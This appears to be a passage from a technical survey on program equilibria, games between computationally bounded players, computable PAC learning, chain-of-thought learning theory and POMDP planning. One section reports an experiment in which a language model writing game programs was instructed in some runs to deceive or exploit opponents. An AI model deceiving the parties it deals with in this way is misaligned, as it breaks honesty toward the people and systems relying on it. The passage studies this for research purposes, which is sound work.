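Two players who want to cooperate might choose different methods. Oesterheld proves that a FairBot and a grounded FairBot cooperate. The grounded program cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the grounded program cooperates. The grounded program therefore cooperates if PA proves that it does. PA can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the grounded program cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

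PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded FairBot. The grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot can't prove that FairBot always defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, the two cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

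In his February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld used a simpler program to explain the compatibility. This program cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, so will the opponent". The proof is easy against a grounded FairBot and doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the grounded program either cooperates outright or copies the action its opponent takes in simulation. These results are reassuring for the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, but they don't show which deal players should choose when several are possible.

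### Simulating more than one opponent

With three players, the grounded FairBot may never finish running, because it has to simulate both of the others. Each program starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations. If ε is below ½, that average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. The probability h that they all finish satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², and the relevant solution for ε below ½ is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs finish with probability 1/9.

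*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player's program, including its own, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list. All the simulations stop at the first number below ε. The programs are in effect playing an imaginary repeated game, and can respond to its whole history. They also have to store simulation results, because otherwise the expected running time would be infinite for small ε.

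With a shared list, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. Without a shared list, simulation isn't enough to sustain all of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two pirates can defect and take 14 each, leaving the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

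Suppose the first pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time, in such a way that any one simulator notices with probability at most three quarters. The other two pirates have to hire the lawyer together to stop her, but they run separate simulations, so both notice with probability at most 9/16. If they hire the lawyer whenever they notice, she averages

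9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. Punishing her by defecting doesn't work either. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that only simulates the others can make full cooperation an equilibrium here, under a mild condition about halting. CliqueBot-style programs can.

Running more simulations sometimes helps. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and either keeps all $6 or returns $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 does best to cheat by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, for an average of $2.25. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, a player 2 who cheats with probability g averages (1 − g)²(2 + 4g). This is highest, at $2, when g = 0, so player 2 always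 returns $4. No one yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers.

### Language models as programmers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used random numbers were harder to classify.

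They then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. Each run had ten rounds of submissions, and the programs played a ten-turn game in each round. Before writing a new program, the model could read its opponent's previous one, and the program received the opponent's current code. The researchers ran every pairing ten times, with three sets of instructions that told the model to maximize its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped. One game was a prisoner's dilemma that paid 5 for defecting against a cooperator. In the other, the Coin Game, players moved around a grid and lost points when the opponent took coins of their colour.

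Players generally earned most against cooperative opponents, and deceptive players did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round of submissions, and much less after that. Programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, while those for the Coin Game became more complicated.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

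The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions and doesn't check whether some other program would do better. Each prisoner's dilemma also lasts ten turns, so a program could reward cooperation without reading any code. The experiment supports the claim that models can analyse each other's programs more strongly than the claim that they will find the equilibria of a single-round program game.

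### Too many equilibria and too little visible code

Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often welcome, because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. Players can also fail to agree on a good equilibrium. If each submits a program that insists on the 3.4 share and punishes anything else, both defect and get 1.

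Shared random numbers make compromise easier, since the players can then reach any average of two equilibrium payoffs. Another approach is to tell players only how similar their opponent is to them. Oesterheld and others found conditions under which only good equilibria then remain.

A more practical objection is that people rarely get to see an opponent's source code. Trading firms constantly deal with each other through programs, but they keep the code secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. Where both sides can gain from cooperation, they have a reason to publish their code. Oesterheld's example is a charity that reveals the program it uses to decide on donations. Governments and companies are also partly transparent, through constitutions, laws and public commitments. This transparency depends on others being able to check that the published program is the one in use.

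Players may not have to reveal everything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the grounded FairBot to players with private information, whose programs can make disclosure depend on what the other programs do. A player using a language model could also be partially transparent by showing an opponent the prompt but not the model's weights. The opponent could learn a good deal from the prompt, even if the weights would be impossible to interpret.

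## Games between players with limited memory or costly computation

Program equilibrium requires players to read each other's code. Limits on memory or penalties for computation can also change the outcome of a game, even when players see only each other's moves. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, in which players without such limits never cooperate.

Suppose two players play 100 rounds with the payoffs used above: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. No rounds follow round 100, so each player gains 1 by defecting there, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect in round 100 regardless of what happened earlier. Since their choices in round 99 can't change this, they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.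 Each player gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout, and every Nash equilibrium of the game has this outcome.

In this argument, players can choose any function from histories to moves. For ten rounds there are 2^1023 such functions, as in the ten-step example for UDT1.1. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for 100 rounds, the number of functions has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

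### Too few states to count the rounds

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always defecting requires one state, while grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, requires two. The smallest automaton for a policy has one state for each distinct way the policy can continue after some history. That number depends only on the function, so limiting the number of states limits which functions a player can choose.

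The best reply to grim trigger over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 301 points instead of 300. An automaton must count the rounds to do this, because its opponent makes the same move every time. It needs 100 states, since if it repeated a state in the first 99 rounds, it would cooperate forever. A smaller automaton can defect in round 99 at the latest, which earns 294 + 4 + 1 = 299. If both players are limited to the same number of states, anywhere from 2 to 99, two grim triggers are in equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the result in this form.

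*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Abraham Neyman, 1985) gives a theorem that also applies to players with more than enough states to count the rounds. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough and each player's limit is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the upper limit is a billion states, though the theorem doesn't establish whether 1,000 rounds is enough.

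These equilibria work by making the players remember something other than the round number. The players open with a short series of random moves, and their later behaviour has to depend on those moves. Remembering ten such moves takes 2^10 = 1,024 states, because each possible series leads to different behaviour. An automaton that also counted the next 90 rounds would need about 90 times as many. With a limit of 3,000 states, it can remember the opening or count the rounds, but not both, and the opponent punishes it if it forgets the opening.

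The method fails once both limits are exponential in T. An automaton with 2^T − 1 states can have one state for every history of the opponent's moves, so it can follow any function, and backward induction applies again. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that 2^(T−1) states each (about 6 × 10^29 for 100 rounds) are enough to make constant defection the only equilibrium. But Neyman shows that long games have near-cooperative equilibria if just one player's limit grows with T but more slowly than any exponential, however many states the other player has.

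This is not a very convincing explanation of why people cooperate. People don't seem to exchange random moves and memorize them, and *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern would collapse if players sometimes made mistakes. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium under any limit. The theorem does show that backward induction depends on an enormous policy space, since even very generous limits on memory allow cooperation.

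Exponential differences in size also matter in competitive games. In infinitely repeated matching pennies, a player with n states can pick n moves at random and keep repeating them. Ben-Porath proved that an opponent gains almost nothing from having more states if their number grows subexponentially in n. With somewhat more than 2^n states, the opponent can try guesses at the sequence until one fits, and then win every round.

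### When every state has a cost

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) puts no limit on the number of states in a player's machine. The game goes on forever, and players care about their average payoff, but when two machines earn the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states. Without this preference, grim trigger can sustain cooperation, because there is no last round.

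This preference is enough to stop a pair of grim triggers from being an equilibrium. Since nobody defects, neither machine ever enters its punishment state. Either player can save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, and will still get 3 a round. But the other player could then defect without being punished. Grim trigger and "always cooperate" are different functions, but they produce the same moves against grim trigger, so the player prefers the one that needs fewer states.

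A punishment state can survive if the machine has another use for it. Consider a machine with two states:

- State 1: defect. If the opponent also defects, go to state 2. Otherwise stay.
- State 2: cooperate. If the opponent also cooperates, stay. Otherwise go back to state 1.

Two copies of this machine defect once and then cooperate forever. A one-state machine can't do as well against it. If the one-state machine always cooperates, it gets 0 because its opponent stays in state 1. If it always defects, its payoff alternates between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5. Two copies of the original machine therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

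Rubinstein's "semi-perfect" equilibrium adds the requirement that neither player wants to replace their machine at any later point in the game. After the first round, state 1 is no longer needed, so each player would rather have a one-state machine that always cooperates. Rubinstein proves that no semi-perfect equilibrium leads to lasting mutual cooperation. Apart from permanent defection, the only possibility is a cycle in which the players take turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs used here, taking equal turns gives each player an average of 2. Threats can still help sustain an equilibrium, but only if the machine carries them out with states that it uses regularly anyway. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed the weaker case in which players choose their machines only at the start.

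In November 2026, Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, worked out how high the cost can go before mutual cooperation disappears from the Nash equilibria. If each state costs λ a round, the two-state machine above scores 3 − 2λ against its copy, while constant defection scores 2.5 − λ. Players therefore keep the two-state machine as long as λ is at most 0.5. Muhammad and Joseph call it a password machine, because the opponent has to defect at the right time to unlock cooperation. A password of N defections needs N + 1 states. In this game it survives costs up to

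(2N − 1) / (N(N + 1)),

which is 0.5 for N = 1 and N = 2 and lower for longer passwords. They prove that no other kind of machine can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher cost than the best password. Longer passwords are useful in games with a greater temptation to defect, because a constant defector then has to sit through more rounds of mutual defection between one exploitation and the next.

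Above a cost of 2, constant defection is the only equilibrium in this game, and they conjecture that the same is true above 0.5. Any positive cost also eliminates some of the average payoffs that are possible when states cost nothing, because there are infinitely many such payoffs but only finitely many machines worth using. This result applies to players who each settle on one machine. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) shows that if players can choose their machines at random, all the payoffs allowed by the folk theorem become possible again in the limit as the cost of memory falls to zero.

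### Machine games

Counting states leaves out most of what makes a computation demanding, such as how long it runs on a difficult input. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) therefore let players choose Turing machines. In a machine game, each player's machine takes the player's private information as input and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input, which can represent running time, memory, program length or the use of random numbers. Each player's utility depends on everyone's information, actions and complexity. Two machines that compute the same function can therefore give a player different utilities, which makes the problem code-dependent. The model doesn't count the effort of finding the best machine, just as bounded optimality doesn't count the designer's work.

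Halpern and Pass's first example has a single player, who sees a random odd number of n bits and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. In standard game theory, the player always works out the answer, however large n is. In a machine game, this is worthwhile only if the computation costs less than $1.

About 3% of odd 100-bit numbers are prime, so always answering "composite" loses about $27 on average. If every real computation is too expensive, the best program takes the $1 without testing the number. If short divisions are cheap, a better program divides the number by 3, 5 and 7, answers "composite" if any of them divides it exactly, and otherwise takes the $1. It finds a divisor for 54% of odd numbers and earns $1.54 on average, before subtracting the cost of computation.

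The example also breaks a rule of ordinary game theory, that a strategy which is best on average is also best for each piece of private information that might come up. For any particular prime, a program that immediately prints "prime" earns $2. A lookup table could combine the right answers for all the numbers, but no program can compute that table with so little computation. For every input, there may therefore be a program that does better than the best program overall and uses no more computation.

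### A game without an equilibrium

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that each player loses a further 1 point for using a deterministic machine or 2 points for using one that randomizes. Before this deduction, the payoff from randomizing is an average of the payoffs from the three moves, so the best single move does at least as well, and its deduction is 1 point smaller. Neither player will therefore randomize in equilibrium. But if both players' moves are fixed, at least one of them could do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

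The game can lack an exact equilibrium even if using random numbers does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Suppose that only steps after the first 10,000 reduce it. A machine that uses at most t fair coin flips can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^t, so it can't play each move with probability one third. It could flip two coins, assign one move to each of three results and flip again on the fourth, but there is no limit to how many flips this might take. But if both machines use this method and play rock when the first 10,000 steps run out, neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching machines.

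Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under either of two sets of conditions. Both sets require that there are finitely many possible pieces of private information and that a program can calculate the probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.

- Computation is free, and there is a limit on the length of a machine's output. The game is then an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The harder part of the proof shows that at least one equilibrium uses only probabilities that a machine can compute.
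- Computation may be costly, but players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and can randomize among them for free. Each machine then counts as a single action in a finite game, with its costs already subtracted from the payoffs.

They also use machine games to explain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. Each machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. The only way to do better against tit-for-tat than by playing it too is to defect in the last round, which requires memory to track the round number. If this defection gains 2 and each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the gain in a 50-round game is worth 2 × 0.9^50, or about 0.01. If using memory reduces a machine's payoff by more than that, two copies of tit-for-tat are an equilibrium.

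This is much simpler than memorizing random moves, but a theorist who can choose the costs of computation can explain almost any behavior. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that suitable costs can make any computable strategy the best one. Their explanation of cooperation can still be tested. If people find it hard to keep track of the round number, showing them a counter should change how they play.

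### Finding an equilibrium

Limits on computation can also make equilibria easier to find. By the folk theorem, players in an endlessly repeated game can agree on a schedule of moves and punish anyone who departs from it. For two players, this gives a fast way to find an equilibrium. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that for three or more players the problem is PPAD-hard, even for an approximate equilibrium. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played once.

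The proof adds a third player to a two-player game, a "kibitzer" who criticizes the other two players' moves. Each round, the kibitzer names one of them and an alternative move, and receives from that player whatever the player would have gained by making it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can say that the first should have defected, and receives 4 − 3 = 1. If both defect, neither could have done better by switching, so the kibitzer can't get more than 0. In any equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer, the two players must hold the kibitzer to 0, which they can do only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of two-player single-round games.

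Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but change the assumptions about the players. Their players are Turing machines that run in polynomial time, and so are any machines that a player might switch to. The machines can also store secrets from one round to the next. If secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. The players use the following strategy:

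1. Repeat an agreed sequence of moves.
2. If someone departs from it, the others use their moves as 0s and 1s to publish encryption keys. One of them then sends the rest a random number in encrypted form.
3. They expand this number into a long series of random-looking numbers, and use the series to coordinate a punishment that lasts forever.

The punished player sees every message but can't decrypt any of them, and so can't predict the punishers' moves. Sharing random numbers also makes the punishment easy to calculate. If the punishers had to randomize independently, even estimating how far they could push down a player's payoff would be NP-hard. Cooper and colleagues' programs needed an outside source of shared random numbers, whereas these players generate their own during the game.

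This kind of equilibrium guarantees less than an ordinary one. A player with unlimited time could break the encryption and profit by deviating, but the definition excludes such players. It also applies only to an infinite sequence of ever larger games, because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a single game of fixed size. For each machine a player might switch to, the possible gain must fall below a small margin ε once the games are large enough, but the required size may depend on the machine. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about any particular game. The margin is needed partly because a slightly slower machine can often beat a given polynomial-time machine, so there may be no best reply.

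The threat in step 3 may also be empty, since punishing someone forever can hurt the punishers. Halpern and colleagues construct a second strategy that remains an approximate equilibrium after any history, with punishments that end after a while. Requiring equilibrium after any history creates another difficulty. Once a player has published a key, some program already contains the matching secret and can read all the messages, even though nobody can find that program quickly. A definition that considers every program a player could switch to has to include this one. The players therefore change their keys often enough that a player would gain very little from knowing any one of them.

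## Learning a function and learning a program

The players who punish a cheat with encrypted messages rely on a gap between information and computation. Learners face the same gap, because a set of examples may contain enough information to identify a good rule even when finding that rule takes far too long. Learning theorists therefore study separately how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. The number of examples depends on which functions the learner considers, and the computation can also depend on how the learner represents them.

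### How many examples are enough

The standard model is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an unknown target function labels each one 0 or 1. After m labelled examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution. This error should be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner's performance is measured against a set of functions H, called its hypothesis class. Suppose that H is finite and contains the target.

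With enough examples, any hypothesis that fits all of them will do. A hypothesis with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H has at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits everything is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Let ε be 0.05 and δ be 0.01. There are about 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and they compute at most that many functions, so ln|H| is at most about 70. The learner needs (70 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,500 examples, regardless of how many inputs are possible or how long the programs run. If H instead contains all Boolean functions on 20 bits, it has 2^(2^20) members, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, although there are only 2^20, or about a million, possible inputs.

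The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary. But no learner can generalize when the class contains all functions. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that a coin toss determines the target's value on each one. The labels the learner has seen then give no information about the others, so any method is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. After 1,500 examples its average error is still 49.9%, and it takes about 2.4 million to bring this down to 5%. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. A learner can generalize only if it favours some functions over others, for example by limiting the length of their programs.

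For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number d such that the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. For example, the rules "sound the alarm if the smoke density exceeds t" form an infinite class, with one rule for each t. At any given density, some rules sound the alarm and others don't. But no rule sounds it at a lower density and not at a higher one, so the class can't label two densities in every possible way, and its VC dimension is 1. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) recall in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that a learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. The class of all functions on 20 bits has d = 2^20.

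### Finding a program that fits

The 1,500 examples would be enough to identify a good program of up to 100 bits, but the simplest way to find it is to test the programs one by one. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 such programs, so a computer that tested a trillion a second would need 80 billion years. To avoid getting stuck on a program that never halts, the computer can run all of them in turn, a few steps at a time. If some program fits the examples, this method eventually finds one, but no computable formula gives an upper limit on how long it takes.

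Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, regard learning the class of all short programs as hopeless in practice, and add a limit on running time. Every test then ends, but there are just as many programs to test. If P equalled NP, there would be a faster way to search, because checking that a time-limited program fits the examples is quick. The claim that the search is hard therefore depends on unproved assumptions, though most computer scientists accept them.

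### The same functions in a different language

Sometimes a learner can avoid a hard search by writing its hypotheses in another form. A 3-term DNF formula joins three terms with "or", where each term joins variables or their negations with "and". An example is

(A and B) or (C and D) or E.

Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that finding a 3-term DNF formula that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. Their proof converts the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, into the problem of finding such a formula. Each point has a variable. Each point also has an example with label 1 in which only its variable is 0, and each link has an example with label 0 in which only the variables of its two points are 0. If a colouring exists, the formula can have one term for each colour, which requires the variables of all points not of that colour to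 be 1. A red point's example then satisfies the red term, and likewise for the other colours. A link's example satisfies no term, because its two points have different colours and so every term includes at least one of their variables. Conversely, any 3-term DNF formula that fits the examples yields a colouring. A fast method for finding these formulas would therefore also give a fast method for colouring networks with three colours.

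But every 3-term DNF formula has an equivalent in 3-CNF, which joins clauses of up to three variables or negations with "and". To find it, take one item from each term in every possible way. The formula above becomes

(A or C or E) and (A or D or E) and (B or C or E) and (B or D or E).

Learning in 3-CNF is easy. The learner starts with every possible clause (9,920 for 20 variables) and deletes each clause that is false on an example with label 1. The conjunction of the remaining clauses fits all the examples. But learning in 3-CNF needs more data than learning in 3-term DNF, because 3-CNF can express many more functions. With the same ε and δ as before, the finite-class bound is about 1,400 examples for 3-term DNF and 138,000 for 3-CNF.

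A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, written in the form that defines the class, while an improper learner may output anything. A designer who cares only about the answers has no reason to insist on a proper learner.

For some classes of functions, letting the learner write its hypothesis in a new language doesn't help. Cryptographers believe that there are small circuits, each containing a secret key, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. If they are right, no efficient learner can predict new outputs much better than chance, because its predictions would distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. This holds even though 100-bit keys give only 2^100 such functions, and about 1,480 examples are enough to identify a good one with unlimited computing time. Joshi and colleagues list several assumptions, including the difficulty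 of inverting RSA encryption, any one of which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small circuit of a certain fixed depth, even improperly and even with an error just below one half.

### Classes that no program can learn

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In this theorem, a "learner" is any function from sets of examples to hypotheses. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues found that a finite VC dimension is no longer enough for PAC learnability if a program has to compute the learner and its hypotheses, even with no limit on running time.

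A small example shows how a proper learner can fail. For each program i in a numbered list of all programs, there are two inputs to label, a_i and b_i. For every i, the class contains a hypothesis that labels only a_i with 1. If program i halts, the class also contains a hypothesis that labels both a_i and b_i with 1. The VC dimension is 1, and a program can list the whole class by running all programs in parallel.

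Now suppose that only a_i and b_i occur, equally often, and that both have the label 1. The learner must do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, even if none fits perfectly (agnostic learning). If program i halts, a proper learner must choose the hypothesis that labels both inputs 1, because every other hypothesis has an error of at least 50%. If program i never halts, that hypothesis isn't in the class. Checking whether the learner's hypothesis labels both inputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can be a proper agnostic learner for this class. An improper learner avoids this problem because it can label both inputs 1 whether or not program i halts.

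In *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), Sterkenburg constructed a class with finite VC dimension that an uncomputable function can learn but no program can, even improperly. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) gives the exact condition for improper learning by a program. For some number d, there must be a program that takes any d + 1 inputs and finds a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees that such a labelling exists, but not that a program can find it. The same paper describes a class that programs can learn properly, although no program can calculate a limit on how many examples they need.

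### Learning from the steps as well as the answers

Joshi and colleagues study what changes when a learner sees how the target reached each answer. In their model, a generator reads a string of tokens, adds one token to the end, and repeats with the longer string, as a language model does. After T steps, the last token is the answer, and the tokens before it form a chain of thought.

The generator can simulate any Turing machine with S states that runs for T steps. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement for one step. The machine's table of instructions has 3S entries, since in each state the machine may read 0, 1 or a blank. Each entry combines one of S next states, one of two symbols to write and one of three movements (left, right or none), which gives 6S possible values per entry and (6S)^(3S) possible tables. With 10 states this is 60^30, or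 about 2 × 10^53, and the finite-class bound gives about 2,550 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

The running time T doesn't affect this number, because the machine uses the same table at every step. A machine that runs for a million steps takes no more examples to learn than one that runs for a hundred. If a machine had a separate table for each step, the bound would grow in proportion to T.

About 2,550 examples are enough whether or not the learner sees the steps, but the steps make the computation far easier. From the answers alone, the obvious method is to search 2 × 10^53 tables. A learner that sees the steps can copy the table from them:

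1. Replay the recorded movements and symbols to find which symbol the machine is about to read.
2. Take the machine's current state from the latest token.
3. Copy the next token into the table entry for that state and symbol.

The learner repeats this for every step of every example and fills any remaining entries arbitrarily. The procedure takes polynomial time. A wrong entry causes few errors, because with enough examples, few new inputs are likely to use an entry that no example used.

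The steps can also distinguish programs that compute the same function, such as COUNT and TIE-BREAK in the fire-alarm example. Joshi and colleagues therefore point out that whether a class is learnable from steps depends on the generators, not only on the functions they compute.

They prove that seeing the steps makes an essential difference for a simpler type of generator, which adds up weights for the last d bits and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. A learner that sees the steps can find suitable weights in polynomial time by linear programming. Under the cryptographic assumptions above, no polynomial-time method, even an improper one, can learn these generators without seeing the steps.

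For infinite classes of generators, learning from the steps can also reduce the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues showed that learning from answers alone may take a number of examples proportional to T, while learning from the steps takes at most about log T times as many as learning to predict a single token. Hanneke and colleagues proved that with the steps, the number doesn't have to depend on T at all if the VC dimension is finite. They also showed that with answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class.

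Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, give a simple method that, for a vocabulary of two tokens, needs the smallest possible number of examples, up to a constant factor. They train several generators on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. For a million steps and δ = 0.01, 28 generators are enough. Any one generator may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but for most prompts the majority is right at every step. An earlier method also achieved this minimum, but had to build an enormous graph for every new prompt.

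These results assume that a generator in the class produced the examples, and that the recorded steps are the ones it actually used.

### Planning with limited memory

Restricting the policy space can also make planning easier in an environment the agent already knows. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment has finitely many hidden states. The agent's actions change the state with known probabilities, and each observation gives only partial information about the state. An unrestricted policy can be any function from histories to actions. A finite-state controller, like the automata in repeated games, uses its current memory state and latest observation to choose an action and its next memory state.

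Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and each sound the agent hears comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, the prize is on that side with probability 97%. To listen until that point, the agent needs only three memory states: equal counts, left ahead by one, and right ahead by one. In other problems, no finite number of memory states is enough for the best policy, because different histories can lead to infinitely many probabilities for the hidden state.

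Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and ask whether some policy can guarantee a given long-run average with probability 1. The answer depends on both the policy space and the target:

| Policies allowed | Average reward of 1 | Average reward of at least a given number |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the history | undecidable | undecidable |
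| Controllers with any finite number of states | decidable (EXPTIME-complete) | undecidable |

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. An EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. Requiring finite memory therefore makes the question decidable for an average of 1. It remains undecidable for lower targets because the controller can still have any finite number of states.

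Fixing the controller's number of states in advance makes the problem easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) considers randomized controllers with discounted rewards. Deciding whether a controller of the fixed size can reach a given value is NP-hard, but it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory.

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes planning with discounted rewards as undecidable when policies are unrestricted, even if the plan only has to be near-optimal. This seems too strong, because a program can ignore distant rewards, as the approximations to AIXI do, and still plan near-optimally. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less than the one before, planning only the first 100 steps loses less than 0.0003 in total.

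### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a theory of agents that combines learning, planning and limits on computation. She hopes the theory can be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned with its users' values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and lists its uncomputability as the first problem. The obvious solution of limiting the running time or memory of the programs in the Solomonoff prior typically makes the agent computable, but the agent still takes far too long to choose an action. Kosoy suggests that such limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a programming language builds complicated programs out of simple parts.

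Efficient learners exist for environments with few states, but a realistic model would have far too many. A hundred objects with two states each have 2^100 combinations. Kosoy is therefore looking for a "frugal universal prior", which would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough to describe the real world, and allow an agent to find a good policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. She thinks deep learning may already use something like it.

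Learning by acting has two difficulties that passive learning doesn't. One is the risk of irreversible traps, which makes even approximating the policy with the best average result NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses. The other is that useful information can be hard to reach. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering a 20-bit password. A passive learner classifying random passwords as right or wrong could call them all wrong and almost never make a mistake. The agent gets no reward that way, so it has to try one password after another, as in Sunehag's search for a secret string.

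Kosoy also proposes metacognitive agents, which can run programs and observe the results as well as act on the outside world. Such an agent could hold the simple hypothesis that the world follows a certain program and still be uncertain what that program will do. Running a program rarely causes irreversible harm, so the agent could learn about computation by trial and error and use the results to plan its actions in the outside world more carefully.

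Some of the agenda's latest results concern predicting sequences. If a finite class H contains the true sequence of 0s and 1s, a learner can predict each symbol by a majority vote of the sequences in H that match the symbols seen so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining sequences, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) proves a related result for measures of a sequence's complexity. A predictor whose mistakes grow roughly in proportion to complexity exists exactly when there are few enough sequences of low complexity. But computing a vote among all those sequences may be far too slow.

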